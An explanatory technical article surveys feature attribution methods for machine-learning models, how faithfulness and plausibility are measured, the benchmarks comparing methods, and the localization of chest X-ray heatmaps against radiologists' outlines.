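# Evaluating feature attribution methods in the application where they are used

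## What a feature attribution is and what makes one good

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes in features, such as the pixels of an image or the columns of a loan application, and returns a number, such as the probability that a tumour is present or that a borrower will default. A feature attribution scores each feature by how much it mattered to that number. For images, the scores usually appear as a coloured overlay called a heatmap or saliency map.

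Most attribution methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a model after it has been trained, without changing it. A linear model with a dozen coefficients doesn't need them, because anyone can read the coefficients, but a neural network can have millions, which is too many to read. Developers use attributions to look for faults in a model, and a doctor may see a heatmap next to a computer's suggested diagnosis.

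In symbols, a model $f$ maps an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to a number $f(x)$, and an attribution is a list of scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$. Many methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the features being absent. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes it as an uninformative input, for example a black image, to which the model gives a score near zero. With a baseline in place, one can ask that the scores add up to the difference it makes:

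$$\sum_{i} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property has the name completeness. Some of the methods below satisfy it and some do not.

### Six ways to compute the scores

Occlusion is the most direct. It replaces one feature, or one square patch of an image, with a baseline value, runs the model again and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ set to its baseline value})$$

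Sliding the patch across the image produces a heatmap without requiring access to the model's internals. But because the method covers one region at a time, it can miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two regions is enough for the prediction, covering only one of them doesn't change the output.

Gradient methods use the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes slightly. One backward pass through a neural network gives all these derivatives, so the method takes little compute. But a derivative describes the function only near the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

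Their remedy is integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, collects the derivatives along the way, and multiplies their average by the distance the feature has travelled:

$$p(t) = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x, \qquad \phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(p(t)\big)\, dt$$

Here $p(t)$ is the point reached after a fraction $t$ of the way, and $\partial_i f$ is the derivative with respect to feature $i$.

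Between 20 and 300 evaluations of the model are usually enough to approximate the integral. The scores satisfy completeness. Because the integral is multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value, a feature that equals its baseline always scores 0. With a black baseline, for example, a black pixel scores 0 even if the model recognises the object by its dark colour.

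Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the features are the players. Start with no features known, reveal them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

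$N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted Shapley values under the name SHAP. They proved that, among additive feature attribution methods, only Shapley values satisfy all three of these conditions: the scores sum to the prediction, a missing feature scores 0, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes in a way that increases that feature's contribution.

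The theorem does not specify $v(S)$, and most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so a definition has to be chosen. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the known features. A common shortcut treats the features as independent and replaces the missing ones with values drawn from the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, points out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. When income and credit limit move together, the shortcut produces applicants with a very low income and a very high limit, and the model's outputs for these unlikely applicants affect the score. An exact calculation also needs $2^d$ evaluations, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software uses samples instead.

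LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one to it near the input in question. It makes many altered copies of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on each copy $z$, and fits a simple model $g$, usually linear, to the results:

$$\min_g \; \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

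The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity so that few features get a score. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. Lundberg and Lee showed that this regression returns exact Shapley values with one particular choice of weights, but not with LIME's, which its designers chose by rule of thumb.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, a type of image model whose layers produce stacks of coarse grids. Each grid $A^k$ has high values where the network has detected some pattern. Grad-CAM takes the grids of the last such layer, weights each by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds them up and sets negative values to zero:

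$$\text{heatmap} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image, which produces the smooth coloured blobs familiar from medical imaging papers. The blobs indicate a region rather than individual pixels, and their values do not add up to the prediction.

### One prediction, several correct answers

A model with two features is enough to show how these methods part ways. Let

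$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$$

and take the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. When the features can only be 0 or 1, the formula is a logical "or". It could describe a fire alarm with a smoke sensor and a heat sensor, which sounds if either one trips. Here both have tripped.

The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, which is 0 at this input, and by symmetry the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is also 0. Removing a single feature gives the same result: $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1 - 1 = 0$. Shapley values with the baseline $(0, 0)$ instead give each feature 0.5. Smoke raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so its average contribution is 0.5, and the same holds for heat. Integrated gradients also give each feature 0.5, because the derivative at $(t, t)$ on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ is $1 - t$, which integrates to 0.5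 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1.

If we change only the baseline, to $(1, 0)$, the output there is already 1. There is then no difference to divide between the features, and both Shapley values are 0.

| Method | Baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 0 | 0 | Would a slight change in this feature move the output? |
| Single-feature removal | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Would the output fall if this feature alone were absent? |
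| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | What does this feature add, averaged over the orders of arrival? |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much of the rise along the straight path comes from this feature? |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | What does each feature add, compared with a case where smoke was already present? |

These numbers are all correct. An engineer needs the zeros to tell whether the alarm would still have sounded with a broken smoke sensor, and an investigator needs the halves to divide responsibility for the alarm between the two sensors.

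LIME's result here depends on its settings. With equal weight on all four combinations of the sensors and no penalty, the best linear fit gives each feature 0.5 plus a constant of 0.25. The feature scores match the Shapley values, but with the constant they add up to 1.25 at the input $(1,1)$, where the model's output is 1.

Shapley values and integrated gradients do not always agree, even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value and so determines the output. Shapley values split the credit equally, because changing either feature alone from its baseline leaves the output at 0. They call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

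Baselines matter just as much on data with more realistic spread. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a network on simulated data in which one feature had an average of 2 and added its own value to the outcome. The gradient for that feature was close to 1 in every case. Its contribution should average 2 when measured against a baseline of zero, but it is about 0 for a typical case when the baseline is the feature means. A feature can therefore look important or irrelevant depending on the baseline, which many users never see. Koenen and Wright argue that differences of this kind, more than differences in quality, explain why attribution methods so often disagree in practice.

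### Faithfulness and plausibility

Even if several sets of scores can be correct, it still matters whether a given set describes the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

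In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) use a photograph of a car on a road to warn against judging heatmaps by eye. Suppose the classifier predicts "car" because of the road. A faithful heatmap would highlight the road, but most people would call it wrong. Nearly everyone would be satisfied with a heatmap that highlighted the car, even though it would misdescribe the model.

Written explanations show even more clearly that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Developers can train a separate component to imitate human explanations, and its output will read well but need not reflect what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since the judge has no reason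 to doubt it.

They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need the explanations. They also reject scoring explanations against words or regions that humans have marked, because those marks show what the model ought to use, and an explanation has to be faithful to the model even when its prediction is wrong.

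The remaining evidence is indirect, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace the existing tests to three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. The second is that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. The third, which underlies heatmaps, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The fire alarm violates this third assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it, and they expect any simplified account of a complex model to fail somewhere. They therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to be useful.

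### Tests that remove features

The usual way to measure faithfulness is a perturbation test: change or remove the features that an attribution ranks highly and check whether the output moves as the ranking predicts. For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, use two such measures. Let $m(x)$ be the model's probability for the class it predicted and $r$ the set of words that the explanation selects. Then

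$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r \text{ alone})$$

High comprehensiveness is good, because removing the selected words should make the model less confident in its prediction. The sufficiency score is easy to misread, since a lower score means that the selected words come closer to being enough by themselves. When an attribution gives every word a score, someone has to decide how many words count as selected. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn, average the results, and compare them with those from a random ordering of the words.

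Petsiuk and colleagues devised the equivalent for images. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence as the tester removes pixels, most important first. A good ranking makes confidence drop early, so a lower score is better. The insertion score is the area under the curve as the tester adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred image, so a higher score is better.

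A small invented example covers all four measures. An image classifier sees a picture with four parts (head, body, grass and sky), and its confidence in "cow" depends on which parts are visible:

| Visible parts | Confidence in "cow" |
|---|---|
| Head, body, grass, sky | 0.9 |
| Head, body, grass | 0.9 |
| Head, body | 0.8 |
| Head | 0.5 |
| Body, grass, sky | 0.4 |
| Grass, sky | 0.2 |
| Sky | 0.1 |
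| None | 0.1 |

Suppose an attribution ranks the parts head, body, grass, sky, and its top two count as selected. Comprehensiveness is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ and sufficiency is $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$. Deleting the parts in order gives confidences of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With straight lines between these points, the area under the curve is 0.30. Inserting the parts in the same order gives 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, an area of about 0.68. An attribution with the reverse ranking scores badly on all four measures, with comprehensiveness 0.1, sufficiency 0.7, deletion 0.68 and insertion 0.30.

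In real cases, sufficiency and comprehensiveness often disagree. In the fire alarm example, an explanation might select only the smoke sensor when both sensors have tripped. Smoke is enough to sound the alarm, so sufficiency is 0, its best value. Removing smoke changes nothing because the other sensor still sounds the alarm, so comprehensiveness is also 0, its worst value. If the alarm needed both sensors, the same explanation would score 1 on both measures, which is the best comprehensiveness and the worst sufficiency. Two measures of faithfulness can even rank a set of explanations in opposite orders, as happens with credit denials.

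*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduces another attribution method, reports that sharply concentrated heatmaps score better on deletion and spread-out ones score better on insertion. It argues that deletion is the better test because it starts at the real image and stays near it, whereas insertion starts at an arbitrary blank image far from the real one.

The way the tester removes a feature also affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval piece of image on a plain canvas as a balloon. To avoid sharp edges, their insertion test adds pixels to a blurred image. Their deletion test replaces pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues see a basic obstacle in both approaches. The model's confidence may fall because the removed pixels mattered,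 or merely because the altered image is unlike the training data. They found no empirical test that could separate such artefacts from a badly behaved model or a bad attribution method, so they justified integrated gradients by its mathematical properties instead. This justification is also limited, because Shapley values satisfy much the same properties and can still give different scores.

### Measures of localization

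Another group of measures compares a heatmap with a region that a person has marked, such as a box around an object or the outline of a lesion. Intersection over union needs a cut-off that turns the heatmap into a region $H$. With $E$ for the expert's region,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap E|}{|H \cup E|}$$

If the heatmap covers 100 pixels, the expert's outline covers 150, and they share 50, the union is 200 pixels and the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Researchers often count a score above 0.5 as a match. DeYoung and colleagues apply the same calculation to words, comparing the passages a model selects with those human readers marked.

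The pointing game is a less demanding test, which checks only whether the highest point of the heatmap falls inside the marked region. Accuracy is the share of hits, averaged over the object categories. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the game and widened each region by 15 pixels to avoid penalising coarse heatmaps. It also included a control that ignores the model and always points at the centre of the image. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs, this control was right 69.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than one of the real attribution methods on one of the networks. On MS COCO, a harder collection with smaller and more crowded objects, it was right 27.7 per cent of the time. A localization score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a heatmap made without any information about the model.

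Even a high score is primarily evidence of plausibility. It is evidence of faithfulness only if there is separate reason to think that the model relies on the marked region, which it may not, as in the example of the car on the road.

### Three levels of evaluation

None of the measures so far involve anyone using the explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call this functionally-grounded evaluation, the first of three levels that differ in how close they come to actual use. A computer calculates a formal quantity as a proxy for the explanation's quality. This takes little time and money, and it suits methods that are still immature or settings where experiments on people would be unethical. Its weakness is that the quantity may be a poor proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate when earlier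 studies with people have already shown that the quantity is worth optimising.

Human-grounded evaluation gives people, usually without special training, a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Researchers can recruit many participants for such studies and control conditions closely, for example by setting a strict time limit.

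In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients or fraud analysts reviewing transactions. The evaluation measures whether explanations help them do it better, for instance by catching more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the result with how well human-written explanations help other people do the same task. These trials are slow, expensive, and still rare.

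Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, doubt that results from the simpler levels of evaluation carry over to real applications. Hardly anyone's job is to guess a model's output, and they cite an experiment in which people's success at this task, called forward simulation, did not predict whether explanations helped people with an actual decision. Users' opinions of an explanation did not predict this either. Amarasinghe and colleagues ask for a real task with a measure of success that reflects its purpose, real data, users who do the work professionally, and a design that can isolate the explanation's effect.

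Studies can easily fail to isolate that effect. In one study they discuss, five anaesthesiologists tried to predict dangerously low oxygen levels from records of past operations, and did better with a model's risk score and a SHAP explanation than with neither. Because the study didn't test them with the score alone, it is good evidence that the system as a whole helped, but it doesn't show whether the explanation contributed.

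A well-designed trial can show that explanations help users without showing that they are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the explanations would be a true account of the model.

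## Standard benchmarks: the best method changes with dataset and model

Several sets of scores can be correct for one prediction, so attribution methods will sometimes disagree. Experiments are needed to determine how often they disagree in practice and whether one method does best often enough to be a safe default.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought the scores were not comparable, because a LIME score is a coefficient in a linear model and a SHAP score is a share of the prediction. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One recalled a loan denial in which a past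 bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Suppose one method explains a loan denial by debt (+), income (−), age (+) and savings (−), in that order, where a plus means that the feature pushed towards denial. Another method gives debt (+), income (+), savings (−) and job (+). In this invented example the measures come out as follows:

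| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-four lists | 3/4 |
| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 2/4 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same position and sign | 1/4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs among debt, income and savings in the same order | 3/3 |
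| Rank correlation | Similarity of order among the same three, from −1 to 1 | 1 |

Two explanations can therefore agree perfectly or hardly at all, depending on what the user reads off them.

The experiments used six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by regression), the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. One dataset, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some defendants, meaning that one method's ranking of the features was closer to the reverse of the other's than to the same order. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed well with each other, as did integrated gradients and gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly.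 This fits Koenen and Wright's argument that methods disagree because they measure different things, since only integrated gradients and gradient times input take account of the size of the feature's value.

Disagreement was worse on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, and worse still on sentences from news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, disagreement depended on the size of the regions being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole image segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

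Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time it was on offer and gradient times input 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule for choosing a method and five had no answer. These 12 people make up the paper's headline figure of 86 per cent who used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do. Only two participants proposed measuring faithfulness.

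### Rankings on image datasets

Choosing an attribution method from a single faithfulness test would be reasonable if the same method always scored best. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) built the Meta-Rank benchmark to check this in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. It covers eight attribution methods, six convolutional network architectures and four datasets (satellite images, food, everyday objects and scenes), with 13 combinations of network and dataset tested.

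For each combination, Duan and colleagues removed pixels in two orders. Most-relevant-first removal works like the deletion score. In least-relevant-first removal, a good pixel ranking keeps accuracy high for as long as possible. This gave 26 test cases, each with its own ranking of the eight methods. They then compared the method rankings between cases that differed in one respect, and called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong.

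| What differed between the two cases | Comparisons with a strong correlation |
|---|---|
| Network architecture | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal | 0 of 9 |

Some methods' rankings changed a lot across datasets and models. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. It did very well with the VGG-19 architecture on ImageNet, a dataset of images of everyday objects, but came third from last with the same architecture on food images. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, was the worst method for one ImageNet network but much better for two others.

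The rankings were stable within a single training run. For a network trained on satellite images, the order of the methods after 100 or 150 passes through the data was almost the same as after 200, and after 50 it differed only slightly more. A developer who trains a model a little longer probably doesn't need to repeat the comparison. The experiment did not test whether the ranking would stay the same after retraining from a new random start.

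Duan and colleagues also combined the 26 rankings into one leaderboard. If $P$ is the share of cases in which method $p$ beats method $q$, the scores $\kappa$ aim to satisfy

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

Gradient times input came first with 2.32, integrated gradients second with 2.07, and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation, last with −3.97. By the formula, gradient times input would beat integrated gradients about 56 per cent of the time. The leaderboard is a good reason to avoid deconvolution, but it gives little help in choosing between the top two for a new model.

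*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on eight datasets, ranging from MNIST, a set of small grey handwritten digits, to ImageNet. It uses 256 correctly classified images from each dataset to check whether each method beats a heatmap of random numbers. On MNIST, most methods beat the random heatmap on nearly every measure. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, and Grad-CAM and its relatives did much worse than the rest.

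Their comparison of DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP matters to anyone with limited computing power, because the method that needs more computation did not do better on every dataset. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input and passes the differences back through the network. DeepSHAP repeats this over many baselines to approximate Shapley values, which takes much more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60 to 80 per cent of images by most measures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the two were much closer. On MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on a majority of images by almost every measure.

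Even within one dataset, most measures ranked the methods quite differently from one image to the next. Gevaert and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to compare the methods on their own data and model, and to use statistical tests to decide whether a difference is real.

### Measures of faithfulness also disagree

Anyone running their own comparison still needs a measure, and Gevaert and colleagues found that most pairs of measures had low correlations. Methods that score regions did well on some measures, and methods that score single pixels did well on others. Most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first removal did give largely the same information. Gevaert and colleagues checked whether a method scores well on the same images under both removal orders, while Duan and colleagues checked whether the methods rank the same under both, so the first result does not necessarily contradict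 the second.

Similar problems arise with tabular data. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, combined three attribution methods with four baselines and ranked the results on five datasets, using three measures:

- Prediction gap: disturb the $k$ highest-ranked features slightly and record how far the output moves.
- Ablation: disturb features in ranked order and record how quickly the model's performance on the dataset falls.
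- Bottleneck distance: compare the overall shape of one method's explanations with the shapes that the other methods produce, and prefer the method closest to the rest.

They first tried the measures on explanations of known quality. They took the exact scores from a logistic regression and shuffled a growing fraction of them between cases. A sound measure should give steadily worse results as that fraction grows. Ablation behaved this way, but the prediction gap did not, and bottleneck distance barely changed until more than half of the explanations had been shuffled.

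Barr and colleagues conclude that the measures show little consensus, but their detailed results show more agreement than that. On every dataset, ablation and the prediction gap ranked the same three combinations best, in the same order. Bottleneck distance was the exception. They acknowledge that it isn't designed to measure faithfulness, so it will probably pick a poor candidate if most of the candidates are poor.

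The prediction gap also has a weakness, because its rankings can depend on the choice of $k$. On a dataset of spam emails, one baseline ranked first when $k$ was 11 or less, another when $k$ was 12 to 41, and a third when $k$ was above 41. At one setting, random scores ranked above a real explanation.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that such conflicts persist because different measures test different claims about the model. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so one can test it only against a definite claim, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for example, test different claims. More careful measurement cannot settle such a conflict, though it can settle narrower disputes, such as how to approximate an agreed comparison distribution. If this is right, a team has to decide which claim its users will rely on before it picks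 a measure.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by designing tests where they know in advance what a correct attribution should show. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and computed the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned. A program that only traces the edges in a photograph would fail this test because it would draw the same outlines for both networks.

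Gevaert and colleagues repeated this check on all eight of their datasets and counted a rank correlation above 0.2 between the two heatmaps as a failure. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every dataset, while the gradient, integrated gradients and gradient times input passed on every dataset, as Adebayo and colleagues had found. But XRAI, which scores regions, passed on MNIST, where its developers had tested it, and failed on other datasets. So even this basic check needs to be repeated for each application.

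The check is better at ruling methods out than at recommending them. Gevaert and colleagues cite later work showing that pure noise gets the best possible result, because two unrelated heatmaps have no correlation. Guided backpropagation fails the check despite its strong removal-test result with VGG-19 in Meta-Rank, so a good score on a removal test doesn't guarantee a pass.

A more demanding test is to plant a feature that the model must use. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a cancer centre that stamps its X-rays with a timestamp. A model might learn to detect the timestamp instead of the cancer. Adding a timestamp to the training images doesn't prove that the model uses it, because the model could still rely on medical signs. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the labels too, keeping each one with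 probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. They then added an artefact, such as a timestamp, only to images whose new label was positive. With $r = 0.5$, the original content carries no information about the new label, so a model that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of 50 per cent, and a model with 95 per cent accuracy must be using it.

They trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue as the artefact. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these, almost all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region $R$:

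$$\text{share}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|} \approx 1$$

None of the five methods managed this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69 per cent for regions that covered 40 per cent of the image, compared with 40 per cent for a random heatmap. The methods often detected a watermark when it was present but failed to show when its absence was the model's reason for a negative prediction. No method was better at detecting the fainter artefacts, which developers most need help finding, and SHAP did worse on faint watermarks than on bold ones.

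When $r$ is above 0.5, the original image regains some predictive value, and Shapley's rule gives a minimum for the artefact's share of the attribution. The calculation treats the artefact and the rest of the image as two players whose payoff is the accuracy of a perfect model. Accuracy is 0.5 with neither, 1 with the artefact, and at most $r$ with the rest alone. The artefact therefore raises accuracy by 0.5 if it is added first and by at least $1 - r$ if it is added second. Averaging these two gains and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives a share of at least $1.5 - r$, or 0.7 when $r$ is 0.8. Many of the heatmaps fell below this minimum, including some from SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

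Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews, changing every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in the others. They examined attention weights, which some language models assign to each word and researchers sometimes treat as attributions. The model was over 97 per cent accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6 per cent of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words.

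Zhou and colleagues recommend doing a "dry run" before explaining the real model, by training another model that is certain to use a known feature and checking whether the planned method finds it. If the method misses the feature, that is a strong reason not to use it to look for that kind of artefact. Finding the feature is weaker evidence in the method's favour, because the real model may depend on something subtler that nobody thought to test.

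### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

In Zhou and colleagues' test, the model still learns its own way of using the planted feature. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) removes this uncertainty by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand, so each network shows one simple behaviour. In the "conflicting" network, one feature cancels the effect of another, much as a recent dose of fever medicine makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In the "interacting" network, a yes-or-no feature changes how much another feature counts. The table gives the average squared error of each method's scores, so 0 is perfect.

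| Method | Conflicting features | Interacting features | Logical "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.000 | 3.287 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.352 |
| LIME with a linear model | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

The best method changes with the behaviour even in networks this simple. Sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them probably comes from how each one estimates them rather than from the theory.

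A method can have an error in this table even when it describes the network correctly. Lee and colleagues calculated the correct scores by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero, so a method designed to measure something else will look wrong. The ranking also depends on how a network carries out its task. When they trained ordinary networks on the data with conflicting features, the error of integrated gradients fell to 0.060, about the same as the 0.068 of Shapley sampling. Lee and colleagues warn that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones.

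The benchmark is more reliable as a test of software. One hand-built network has inputs that cannot affect its prediction, but the DeepLIFT implementation in the widely used Captum library gave them large scores. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied in the wrong place. Correcting its position reduced the error from 62.9 to 0. A practitioner comparing methods on real data could easily have blamed DeepLIFT itself rather than the implementation.

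They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, and measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. Removing one word at a time scored a perfect 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67 and integrated gradients 0.04. On a version that responded to the trigger less reliably, the methods ranked in the same order, but every score was below 0.08. Integrated gradients came last on both language models, although it had scored perfectly on two of the hand-built networks.

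*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) reports a more stable ranking in a comparison of 15 methods on three image datasets and two classifiers, using nine measures. Several recent variants of integrated gradients use an image generator to find a curved path from a noise image to the input, in place of the usual straight line from a black image. These variants change both the baseline and the path, so Kavak and Wachinger tested each change separately. Straightening the path between the same two endpoints left the explanations as good as before or better. Giving each image another image's noise baseline improved the deletion score in every setting.

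This suggested that the generator was unnecessary. They averaged ordinary integrated gradients over several baselines of random noise, and this simple method came first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. They were testing their own proposal, and only on image classifiers, but the result shows that a good choice of baseline can help across several models and datasets.

The review of the competing methods also found a problem with using benchmark scores as evidence. One of the methods, DiffIG, had been trained to choose paths that score well on a combination of insertion and deletion, the same measure its developers used to evaluate it. When they switched this guidance off, DiffIG kept 96 to 99 per cent of its best score.

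## Chest X-rays: does the heatmap show what the model used?

Nobody knows in advance which part of a real chest X-ray a model relied on, so researchers can't check a heatmap against a known answer as they can in tests with planted features. But radiologists can outline the area where a disease is visible, and many vendors of X-ray software already display heatmaps alongside their models' findings. Researchers therefore started by comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines. In 2026, two groups went further and altered the X-rays to see which parts the model's answer depended on.

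### Overlap with radiologists' outlines

A team at Stanford University published the best-known comparison, CheXlocalize, in 2022. The team trained convolutional networks on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and explained their predictions with seven methods: Grad-CAM, the related methods Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 patients and covered ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, lung lesions, and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes.

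Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the reference is the human benchmark, which is needed because experts disagree about where, say, a cloudy patch of lung ends. No heatmap could therefore be expected to match the reference perfectly.

Grad-CAM with the DenseNet-121 network generally did best. Its overlap with the reference, measured by intersection over union (IoU), was 24.0 per cent worse than the human benchmark on average and 76.2 per cent worse for lung lesions. These differences are relative, so if the human score were 0.50, a 24 per cent gap would mean a heatmap score of 0.38. In the pointing game, Grad-CAM was 29.4 per cent worse than the human benchmark on average and 65.9 per cent worse for lung lesions.

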